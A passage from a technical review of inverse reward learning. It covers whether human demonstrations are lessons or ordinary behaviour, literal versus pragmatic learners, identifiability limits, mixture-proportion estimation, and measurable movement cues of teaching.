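3. The literal learner is the best possible response to an actor, so with an actor it does at least as well as the pragmatic learner.

It follows that a teacher mistaken for an actor never produces a lower score than an actor mistaken for a teacher.

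The proof requires the learner to respond perfectly to the kind of person it expects. The teacher can be clumsy or irrational, as long as a literal learner learns at least as much from their teaching as from their ordinary behavior. Even this weaker assumption can fail, because a robot operator who exaggerates every movement for an imagined child might teach the robot less than if they had just done the job.

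The proof ranks scores, but a learner's designer needs to compare how much each mistake lowers the score. Misreading a teacher lowers it by $S_{TP}-S_{TL}$, and misreading an actor lowers it by $S_{AL}-S_{AP}$. Either difference can be larger. A learner may score higher when it misreads a teacher than when it misreads an actor simply because lessons contain more information. That doesn't help the designer, who can choose how to read the recordings but not who made them.

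A game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates the consequences of a wrong guess. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already down, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in A and the person puts a block at the side. An actor who wants A always does this, and an actor who wants B does it half the time. The literal robot's belief in A therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so the robot finishes shape B.

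A person who wants A can't prevent this, because the other move, a block on top, also leads to B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that neither move gets the person A whenever the robot's starting belief in A is below one third, however rational the robot assumes people to be. A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B. If the person follows that convention, the robot always builds the right shape, and the person loses nothing by following it.

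Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is inaccurate. They support the argument with proofs and a simulated example, without human participants. But we can work out what happens in their game when the person is only acting. Suppose one person in five wants A:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
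| Person teaching | 80% right | 100% right |
| Person acting | 80% right | 60% right |

The literal robot always builds B, which is right for four people in five. The pragmatic robot fails with the 40% of actors who want B and happen to start at the side. The scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, with a tie in the middle, but a wrong guess about intent in either direction lowers the score by the same 20 points. In this game, the pragmatic reading is therefore the better choice when more than half the people are teaching.

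### The test on human paths

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the paths that Ho and colleagues had collected on the grid with orange, purple and blue tiles. Each learner inferred the most probable of the eight reward functions from a person's path. For the models of acting and teaching, Milli and Dragan used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found fit the paths best.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were acting than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic learner had no detectable advantage even with people who were teaching, the situation it was designed for. The literal learner did slightly better there, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that literal interpretation works better for teaching.

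With simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal learner, as expected. The problem therefore came from differences between the model and real people. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching much. The acting model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people told only to collect points, but the teaching model was the better fit for just 70.0% of those told to teach. When they simulated a group in which only 70% of people followed the teaching model, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

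They also tried a version in which each person switches between teaching and acting from one move to the next. The best fit for the teaching group as a whole had people choosing half their moves by each model. When every simulated person did this, the pragmatic learner was 97% accurate. But the best fit for individuals varied widely, with some people close to pure teaching and others close to pure acting. Simulating that variation brought accuracy back down to 90%, so a group average can hide much of the loss in accuracy.

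This variation explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic learner more, and Milli and Dragan could not identify them. They consider these unknown departures the strongest reason to prefer a literal learner.

### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

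Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of people did not improve the pragmatic learner's guesses about the reward. The model they gave it, in which people mix teaching with acting, predicted the paths far better than a model of pure teaching or pure acting.

They use an abstract nine-item example to explain how this can happen, which we can retell with drinks. Nine people want either tea or coffee, and we see each of them do one thing: fetch a teapot, fill a kettle or grind beans. Two models give different probabilities for what a coffee drinker will do.

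| | Teapot | Kettle | Beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea drinkers observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee drinkers observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Tea drinkers, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee drinkers, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee drinkers, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the behavior better. It assigns the nine observations a probability of $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, four times the $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$ that model 2 assigns them.

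Now reverse the task and infer each person's drink from what they did, assuming beforehand that tea and coffee are equally likely. Under both models a teapot means tea and beans mean coffee, so only the three people with kettles are in doubt. Model 1 gives each of them a 1/2 chance of either drink, so the probability it assigns to the three correct answers is $(1/2)^3$, or 0.125. Model 2 gives a person with a kettle a 1/3 chance of wanting tea and a 2/3 chance of wanting coffee. Its probability for the correct answers is $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

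Model 1 earned its lead by predicting how often coffee drinkers grind beans, which is no help in telling who wants coffee, because beans give that away under either model. Bayes' rule separates the two skills. For any model $m$,

$$P(\text{goal})\;m(\text{behavior}\mid\text{goal}) \;=\; m(\text{behavior})\;m(\text{goal}\mid\text{behavior})$$

A model can improve the left side by learning more accurately which behaviors are common overall, which is the first factor on the right. It can do this while getting worse at the second factor, the one a learner needs.

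Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It loses in this example only because the learner assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, when two thirds of these people want coffee. With the correct prior, model 1 would win by 0.148 to 0.128. So an exact model of behavior combined with a correct prior is safe. But nobody has either for a large collection of recordings, and if all the available models are wrong somewhere, the one that best predicts behavior may be wrong in a way that matters for inferring intent.

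Estimating each person's degree of teaching may not solve the problem. The usual estimate is the value that best predicts the person's movements. That value could describe their loops and detours very well without helping the learner work out what they want. The test is whether using the estimate recovers the right reward, and that requires some recordings for which the reward is already known.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that calibration of this kind can work for a related quantity: how reliably each person picks good actions, the opposite of the noise $\lambda$ in the acting model. Seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls, working toward five rewards that the researchers had assigned. To infer each reward, the researchers used an estimate of the person's reliability from the other four.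 This worked better than assuming a standard value. In simulations, though, a close fit to behavior did not guarantee the right reward. When simulated people looked only a very short way ahead, many different rewards explained their behavior about equally well. Nobody has shown the same benefit from estimating a person's degree of teaching.

### What knowing the intent is worth

In Experiment 1b of *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the paths from the colored grid and asked them which colors were safe. They told some participants that the person on the screen was communicating with them, and told the others nothing about this.

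The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high for paths from people who were teaching, and about 1.14 times as high when observers knew to expect communication. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, paths from people who were teaching would raise accuracy to about 86%, and knowing to expect communication would raise it to about 82%.

The instructions affected confidence more than accuracy. They raised confidence by 3.6 points, about as much as the teaching paths did (3.3 points), but the teaching paths improved accuracy far more. The study found no clear sign that expecting communication hurt observers who were watching ordinary behavior. People may be more careful than the pragmatic learner in this situation, or the instructions may have made them pay attention.

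Ho and colleagues report that their literal and pragmatic observer models showed the same general pattern as the human observers, which is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's result from the same paths. Ho and colleagues scored the probability that an observer gave to the truth about each color, while Milli and Dragan scored only a single best guess about all three. The advantage of a pragmatic reading in these data seems small enough for such scoring choices to hide it.

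Simulations show larger effects but test something slightly different. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. The acting demonstrator learned only to reach its goals. The teaching demonstrator also earned a reward when its movements made its goal identifiable. When two goals were easy to confuse, the acting demonstrator gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and the teaching demonstrator 9%. Each learner's score below is how often it identified the goal multiplied by how often it could reach it.

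| Demonstrator | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Acting | "Pragmatic" | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Teaching | "Pragmatic" | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Teaching doubled the literal learner's score when demonstrations were scarce and added little when they were plentiful. The "pragmatic" learner did better with both demonstrators, but it never assumes that anyone is teaching it, so this result isn't a counterexample to Milli and Dragan. It practices identifying its own goals from its own movements, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues explicitly distinguish from detecting whether the demonstrator is teaching. The demonstrator also told the learner whether each guess was right, and this feedback isn't available when learning from a collection of old recordings.

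In a smaller study, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) built a learner that responds to signs of teaching. A demonstrator draws two balls from a bucket of mostly purple ones. If it avoids purple five times in a row, the learner infers that purple balls don't help with any goal. Results were best when the learner made this inference and the demonstrator was teaching. But the task has only three colors and two goals, so signs of teaching are much easier to recognize there than in a kitchen.

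### Other errors in the model of the person

Intent is only one thing that a model of people can get wrong, and researchers disagree about how much damage a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results on both sides. If actions vary continuously, an adversary can alter a person's behavior very slightly, only at the exact actions in the dataset, and cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Real people are unlikely to deviate in such a contrived way. Under smoother conditions, the average error has a limit:

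$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta^*$ describes the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. The term on the right measures how far the person's real behavior $\pi^*$ is from the assumed behavior $\tilde\pi$ in the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ is larger when the data narrow down the reward more. Halving the error in the model halves the limit.

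Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team started by assuming a near-perfect pilot, and as they made the assumed model more like these players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging for efforts to improve models of teaching, although the improved model was built by imitating the same players, not by predicting their behavior from a theory.

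In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards misleadingly and assume, usually falsely, that exactly one reward fits the data best. Using a measure based on how rewards rank possible behaviors, Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behavior changes smoothly with reward, some small changes in behavior cause large errors in the inferred reward. This includes models that use softmax, as the acting model does. For example, someone who very slightly prefers lawns to pavement walks almost identically to someone with an equally slight preference for pavement. But their preferences rank the routes in opposite order, and a robot that learns the wrong one may act on it as if it were strong.

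Slightly misjudging how much people discount later rewards also removes the guarantee, but getting $\lambda$ wrong does not. The result for $\lambda$ seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating people's reliability badly harmed the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has exact data on how often the person takes each action, and with such data a wrong $\lambda$ does not harm the ranking. Ghosal and colleagues gave their learners five pieces of feedback, and when a learner is set to treat mistakes as rare, each piece strongly affects the reward it infers.

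These are worst-case guarantees, so their absence doesn't mean that an ordinary mistake about intent will be a disaster. For choosing a default, it is more useful to know that several groups independently found overestimating people to be worse than underestimating them. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward underestimating how reliable people are. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves that a robot that overestimates what a person can do can learn the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it at worst learns nothing. Overestimating how much a person meant to convey is the same kind of error.

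### Choosing a reading

A learner should read people literally unless there is evidence that they were teaching. A pragmatic reading is justified if nearly everyone in the data was teaching and if it recovers the rewards more often than the literal reading does in a trial on demonstrations with known rewards. For a mixed group with a known share of teachers, the best choice is the weighted posterior, which weights each intent by its probability. In theory it can't do worse on average than the other two, but it relies on the same model of teaching that failed Milli and Dragan's test, so it needs the same trial.

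How high the share of teachers has to be depends on what the learner might do wrong. Suppose half of all appliances need unplugging before cleaning. A teacher unplugs exactly those. An actor also leaves the harmless ones plugged in, but skips the step 40% of the time when it is necessary. If a share $w$ of people are teaching, then after a robot sees someone skip it, the chance that unplugging was necessary is

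$$\frac{0.4(1-w)}{1+0.4(1-w)}$$

Let unplugging cost the robot 1 point of effort and let cleaning a dangerous appliance with the power on cost 20 points. The literal robot thinks the chance of danger is 29% and always unplugs. The pragmatic robot thinks the chance is zero and never does. Their average losses are:

| Share teaching | Chance of danger | Literal | Pragmatic | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
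| 0% | 29% | 1 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 17% | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 90% | 4% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic robot does better than the literal one only if more than about 87% of people are teaching. The weighted robot matches the better of the two in every row, but only because it uses the true share. Guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. If the weighted robot's estimate is 90% when the true share is 70%, it stops unplugging and loses 2.1 points on average instead of 1. If its estimate is 80% when the true share is 95%, it unplugs needlessly and loses 1 point instead of 0.4.

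The answer depends on the stakes. If cleaning a dangerous appliance with the power on carried a penalty of only 2 points, all three robots would leave it plugged in, and paying someone to label the person's intent would waste money.

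## What the data alone cannot reveal

The weighted robot needs the true share of teachers. Estimating it from the recordings, along with the intent behind each one, works only if the answer is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it. If two different values fit all possible data equally well, the answer is not identifiable, and more recordings of the same kind will not help.

### When teaching looks the same as acting

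In the model by Ho and colleagues, teachers differ from actors by taking revealing routes and looping. But in tasks with only one short route to each goal and a heavy penalty for detours, teachers and actors take the same path, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

We can make this more precise by adding up the teacher's belief bonus over a whole trajectory. The beliefs in between cancel out:

$$\sum_t \kappa\,(b_{t+1}-b_t) = \kappa\,(b_{\text{end}}-b_{\text{start}})$$

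A teacher who values later rewards as much as earlier ones earns a bonus that depends only on how sure the observer is at the end. If the observer will see the walker reach the gate anyway, and this removes all doubt about the walker's goal, every route earns the same bonus and the teacher chooses exactly as an actor would.

The data can also fail to reveal a teacher who cares only a little about the observer. In the example with goals X and Y, the clear route left the observer 8 percentage points more certain, so it is worth $0.08\kappa$ more to a teacher. If it also loses one more point than the short route, only a teacher with $\kappa$ above 12.5 has a reason to take it. A teacher with a lower $\kappa$ takes the short route, as an actor would.

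The same thing happens when the learner only has to copy, which is why Ho and colleagues gave the partner in their experiment a different grid. Behavior cloning is copying, so a robot operator who understands it has little reason to exaggerate, and a recording of their lesson may look like a recording of someone doing the job. A whole set of recordings might still contain a clue. The robots in Sun and colleagues' study learned best from demonstrations that were alike, so a well-informed teacher might stick to one path. But a worker on an assembly line also repeats the same motions, without teaching anyone.

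A likelihood ratio of 1 is harmless if teaching and acting look alike whatever the reward is, because the literal and pragmatic learners then draw the same conclusion. It is harmful if they look alike only on average. Suppose half of all appliances need unplugging, as before, but actors now get it wrong 40% of the time, whether or not the appliance needs unplugging. They then unplug half of all appliances, just as teachers do. If teachers and actors were equally common to begin with, someone who leaves a blender plugged in is equally likely to be either. The recording contains no evidence of the person's intent, but the learner needs to know it, because the chance that the blender needed unplugging is zero if the person was teaching and 40% if they were acting.

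### Intent or taste

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a walker who is allowed on the grass crosses it 75% of the time. A teacher with no preference between the surfaces would do this if $\kappa$ were about 1.65, because the observer's belief ends 2/3 higher after a walk on the grass than on the pavement. An actor would do the same if they liked grass 1.1 points more than pavement. The two explanations fit equally well no matter how many times the walker crosses this park.

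This substitution is always possible. A literal observer's belief is calculated from the movements so far, so a bonus for changing that belief is a bonus for certain movements. We can add the bonus to an actor's own reward and suppose that the actor simply enjoys those movements. In Milli and Dragan's version of the model, the teacher and the actor follow the same softmax rule and differ only in their reward and amount of noise.

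A learner can rule out the explanation that a demonstrator simply likes stepping back and forth if it considers only rewards that don't favor doing so. This was possible on the colored grid because the learner had just eight candidate rewards, none of which favored those loops, but nobody can draw up a list like that for a kitchen.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behavior. The planner covers skill and bias, and can also cover intent, since teaching and acting are two ways of turning the same reward into behavior. They then assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask which combinations of planner and reward fit that behavior.

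Every reward fits. For any reward at all, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior. Some of the matching pairs are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and mechanically does what they do.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans as badly as possible. Someone who keeps off the lawn may be longing to ruin it.

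More observations can't rule out these pairs, because the learner in the proof has already observed everything it could. Whatever the robot does, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward consistent with the person's behavior.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program can produce the behavior with one short extra step, which applies the planner to the reward. A few more lines then build the first two absurd pairs from the behavior, so no explanation can be much simpler than they are. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the third kind of pair is about as simple as the true one. The proofs apply to any programming language in which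 these steps are short to write.

They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that a true account of a person would have to describe every bias in detail, including why irrelevant social security digits change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They point out that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes despite a long search.

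A good objection to the conjecture is that the true pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, because the behavior is complicated too. If people really do act by planning toward goals, the shortest program for their behavior may contain those goals, and an absurd pair built on top of that program would be slightly longer. The argument against simplicity would also seem to apply to physics, where a list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find laws. But correct predictions may be all a physicist needs, while a robot that correctly predicts a person but pursues the wrong reward will do the wrong thing. The reversed pair is also only slightly longer than the true one, so the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter. Simplicity may help more than Armstrong and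 Mindermann allow, but relying on it alone would be reckless.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be derived from observation. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Asking people about their intentions doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Saying "Watch how I do this" is also behavior, and it is evidence of teaching only if we assume that people usually say it when they are teaching.

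We can narrow down a demonstrator's intent considerably with the modest assumption that everyone follows either the acting model or the teaching model. This rules out a person who wants nothing and one who wants to ruin the lawn, but not a walker who likes grass.

### What stays uncertain when the intent is known

A learner that knows the person was acting rather than teaching still can't recover the reward completely. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what remains ambiguous if the person follows a softmax policy. One ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes when a reward arrives without changing what is worth doing. A man ten steps from home who gets 10 points for arriving behaves just like one who gains a point for every step toward home and loses one for every step away. The teacher's belief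 bonus has almost the same form, so it can't be detected when every route ends with the same belief.

The other ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a bus goes to the library half the time and to the park half the time. A passenger who values each destination at 5 points rides it as often as one who values the library at 10 and the park at 0.

Neither ambiguity matters if the learner stays in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the data rank every way of behaving in the same order. That is no longer guaranteed if the environment changes. If the town introduces separate buses, the two passengers will make different choices, and a robot that learned the wrong values will buy the wrong ticket. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, changing just one situation in the environment can cause this kind of mistake.

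Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. The methods can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24% without having to identify one true reward.

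### How many people were teaching

Now suppose that many people cross the park once each. All of them know that the grass is allowed, and 75% walk on it. The share of teachers could be almost anything:

| Share teaching | Teachers on grass | Actors on grass | Everyone on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none present | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

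In the first row, everyone is an actor and most prefer grass, while in the third row, half are teachers and the rest are indifferent actors. Both rows produce the same 75%, so watching a million more people would measure that figure more exactly without showing which row is correct.

It helps to know how one of the groups behaves. Suppose we have separate recordings of teachers, and they always take the grass. Let $h(x)$ be how often teachers do $x$, and let $f(x)$ be how often the mixed crowd does it. The share of teachers can't be larger than

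$$w_{\max} = \min_x \frac{f(x)}{h(x)}$$

where the minimum is over the things teachers do. Here that is 0.75/1, or 75%. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, point out that nearly all existing methods report this maximum as if it were the answer. That is correct only under a condition called irreducibility, which requires that the unknown group's behavior contain no portion of the known group's. In the park, it would mean that actors never behave partly like teachers, so they would have to avoid the grass altogether. If they are actually indifferent, the true share of teachers is 50%, and the methods overestimate it.

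Recordings of actors would work better in this example. If we know from them that actors take each surface half the time, the same formula caps the share of actors in the crowd at 50%. The true share is 50% if teachers never walk on the pavement, because then only actors walk there. Statisticians use the term "anchor" for behavior that only one group shows.

Real teaching data seldom contain such a clean anchor. In the first grid experiment, people who were teaching took the clear path about 61% of the time, and people who were acting took it 35% of the time. If we knew only the acting rate and applied the formula to the teaching group's use of the other paths, we would calculate 0.39/0.65 and conclude that 60% of a group told to teach were acting. This error would not show directly in the data. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026)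 classifies irreducibility and anchors as assumptions about the hidden groups, which can't be tested directly with the mixed data.

Zhu and colleagues show that a few labels can replace the irreducibility assumption. Suppose an expert examines some of the walks on the grass and finds that two thirds were lessons. Multiplying the 75% maximum by 2/3 gives 50%, the correct share. The expert doesn't need to judge the walks on the pavement. If the expert can give only an upper limit on what share of the grass walks were lessons, the corrected estimate may still be too high, but it will be no worse than the original.

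Another solution is to record each person several times. With two crossings per person, we learn two independent numbers, such as the share of people who took the grass twice and the share who took it once. But there are three unknowns: the share of teachers, how often teachers take the grass, and how often everyone else does. A third crossing gives us a third number. If half the people always take the grass and the rest take it 50% of the time, about 6% of people will avoid it on all three crossings. If everyone takes it 75% of the time, fewer than 2% will.

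*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves the general rule. With $m$ kinds of people and no assumptions about how each kind behaves, $2m-1$ records per person are enough, and $2m-2$ sometimes are not. Each person must stay the same kind throughout, and their records must otherwise be independent. People differ in more ways than intent, so assuming two kinds is optimistic. Ten kinds would require 19 records per person. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that fewer records can be enough if the kinds are sufficiently different. Three records per person are enough for ten kinds if no kind's behavior is a weighted combination of the others', but the records must then contain more detail than "grass" or "pavement".

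Long trajectories can serve the same purpose as repeated records. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) groups unlabeled trajectories by comparing what tends to happen next in each. The paper proves that this method recovers every label with high probability if there are enough trajectories and each is long enough for the behavior to settle into a steady pattern. Every pair of groups must also have some common combination of situation and action after which their next situations differ by a minimum amount. In a test with 1,000 trajectories from two 8-by-8 grids, the method labeled 96.6% correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for a standard method started at random.

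This result is easy to misapply to teaching, which the guarantee for decision processes does not cover. Kausik and colleagues deliberately gave both groups the same way of choosing actions, and the two grids responded differently to those actions. Teachers and actors instead choose different actions in the same kitchen, where a dropped egg falls the same way for everyone.

The guarantee for Markov chains, in which the next situation depends only on the current one, looks more promising. If we ignore the actions and record only the situations, different choices will appear as different sequences. But a teacher who repeats a step until the observer understands is responding to the past, which a simple chain does not capture. Demonstrations may also be too short, since in the test the method improved sharply only once trajectories were longer than about 60 steps.

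Another drawback of grouping people or trajectories is that the groups are unlabeled. We might find that half the walkers always take the grass and still not know whether they are teaching or simply prefer walking on it.

### What extra information can settle

More data of the same kind helps only if each recording contains some evidence. If every recording of a person favors teaching by a ratio of 1.01, and the recordings are independent, 463 of them together favor it by 100 to 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a million recordings do not change the odds. Recording the same walker crossing the same park more times will never distinguish a teacher from someone with the matching taste for grass. Nor can we learn the share of teachers by recording more people who each cross once. Breaking these ties requires a different kind of information.

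Recording the same person with and without an audience can help show whether they walk on grass to teach or because they like it. Someone who likes grass will still walk on it when alone, while a teacher will no longer have a reason to prefer it. But people may also act differently when watched because they feel self-conscious. A better comparison keeps the audience and changes what it knows. If the observer has already read a sign permitting people to walk on the grass, there is nothing left to teach, so if the person no longer prefers the grass, that suggests they were teaching. This comparison doesn't help if the most efficient action was also the most informative, because a teacher would choose it either way.

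Recording a person in several environments can help distinguish teaching from ordinary behavior. The collector can choose tasks with two equally good methods, one more informative than the other, so that someone who is teaching can act differently from someone who is just doing the task. Because a person may simply like the informative method, the collector can also change which method is informative. If someone walks on the grass in a park where the rule about grass is unclear, they may be showing that it is allowed, or they may just like grass. In a second park, where the rule about gravel is unclear instead, a teacher will switch to gravel, while someone who likes grass will stay on it.

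Data from several environments also narrows down the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback from the first layout leaves open some rewards that fail in the second, while feedback from the second yields a reward that works in both. The learner can sometimes create this variety itself, as in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), where its actions change the environment the other agent faces. These results depend on people having stable tastes and planning in a roughly known way. Without some such assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs can fit the behavior in every environment.

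A subset of recordings with known instructions can reveal the share of teachers and label the groups. At the rates from the first grid experiment, if a mixed set of people takes the clear path 48% of the time, half of them must be teachers. This works without an anchor, but it doesn't tell us which individuals were teaching. The people in the subset must also behave like those in the rest of the data and follow their instructions. Even in the laboratory, some people who were told to teach apparently didn't.

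People who are teaching often direct something at the audience, such as a glance or the words "watch this". Because these cues are separate from the task, they can reveal the intent to teach even when the person does the task exactly as someone who isn't teaching would. A person who just likes walking on grass has no obvious reason to look up and check that someone is following. But if an employer tells workers to hold every finished item up to the camera, the gesture shows only that they followed the rules.

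## Recognizing teaching in human movement

Someone who pours a glass of water for a learner may lift the jug higher than usual and look up to check that the learner is following. Cameras and motion trackers can measure both, and psychologists have used them to compare people who believed someone was learning from them with people who did not. The tasks were everyday ones, much closer to real imitation data than the grids of colored tiles. The differences they found are mostly small, so a short clip of a stranger is weak evidence of whether that person meant to teach.

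### Turning joints into measurements

Trujillo, Vaitonyte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features*, describe a program that computes the most commonly studied signs. Its input comes from a Microsoft Kinect, an inexpensive depth camera that tracks the positions of 25 joints without markers on the body. After smoothing out jitter, the program takes these measurements:

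| Sign | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Distance | Add up how far the hands travel in three dimensions |
| Height | Find the highest point the hand reaches, relative to the torso, neck and head |
| Peak velocity | Find the highest speed of the dominant hand |
| Submovements | Count the peaks in each hand's speed that reach 0.2 meters per second and are at least 8 frames apart |
| Holds | Count the stretches of 0.3 seconds or more in which both arms move less than a centimeter |

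A submovement is a single burst of motion with its own peak in speed. Reaching for a glass often takes two: a fast movement toward it and a small correction before the fingers close. A teacher who breaks an action into distinct steps should produce more submovements.

The program doesn't measure repetition. One way to add this is to cut the trajectory wherever the hand slows down and compare each piece with the earlier ones by dynamic time warping. This technique stretches and compresses two recordings in time until they match as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Liu and colleagues used it to compare the path of a hand moving a stick with the path of the same hand describing that movement. A small distance between two pieces of one trajectory means that the person did nearly the same thing twice. The count of repeats should leave out those the task requires, because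 scrubbing a desk is repetitive whether or not anyone is watching.

Joint positions don't include eye direction, so measuring gaze toward the audience requires a view of the face. The simplest measure is the share of the clip in which the person is looking at the learner or into the camera.

Trujillo and colleagues checked four of the program's measurements against human judgment, using 111 clips of people miming everyday actions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the program and the main human coder ranked the clips identically. The correlation was 0.83 for height, 0.41 for submovements, 0.33 for holds and 0.11 for peak velocity, the last indistinguishable from no relationship. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that the program measures speed more reliably than people do, since the two human coders often put the same clip in different speed categories. But the coders ranked the clips by speed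 fairly consistently (a correlation of 0.70), so they must have been responding to something in the movement that the program didn't capture. A detector fitted to computed speeds may therefore fail on speeds that annotators estimate by eye.

### Forty performers, with and without a learner

Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, used these measurements to look for signs of teaching in ordinary household actions. They asked 40 people to perform tasks with 31 sets of objects, such as pouring water into a glass or putting the cap on a pen. Each person did every task twice, once with the objects and once miming the action without touching them. Before starting, the participants met a woman who then went into the next room, supposedly to watch them through a camera. Half of them heard that she was learning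 their actions, and the other half that she was learning how the experiment was set up.

Nobody told either group to teach, but the first group had a reason to, so comparing them comes close to comparing teaching with acting. Both groups also believed that the woman was watching, so self-consciousness alone can't easily explain why they moved differently.

The table shows how much higher each measurement was in the group with a learner, in standard deviations for the task in question:

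| Sign | Real objects | Mimed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Height | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Submovements | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Peak velocity | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.31 |
| Hold time | no detectable difference | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Duration | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The group with a learner also spent more of each clip looking into the camera, by 4 percentage points with real objects and 7 when miming.

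With a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the two groups overlap almost completely. If both follow bell curves of the same width, a program using the best cutoff on distance would correctly label 54% of the clips with real objects, compared with 50% by guessing. Even with the largest difference in the table, height in mimed actions, accuracy would be only 57%.

The differences are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The statistical model accounted for differences in movement size between tasks but not between people. Each performer contributed 31 actions to only one context, so a few people who naturally make large movements could produce much of the effect if they were in the group with a learner. Each group had 20 people, which is a small sample for ruling that out.

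Trujillo and colleagues then tested whether people could see the difference. Twenty new participants watched 80 of the 2,480 clips and judged whether each performer had acted for themselves or for the viewer. After one exclusion, the observers were right 60.86% of the time. They recognized 67% of the clips from the group without a learner and 57% of those from the group with one. These average 62%, slightly above the overall figure, and the paper doesn't explain why. How long the performer looked into the camera strongly predicted the observers' answers. Once the statistical model included gaze, the measurements of movement didn't improve its predictions.

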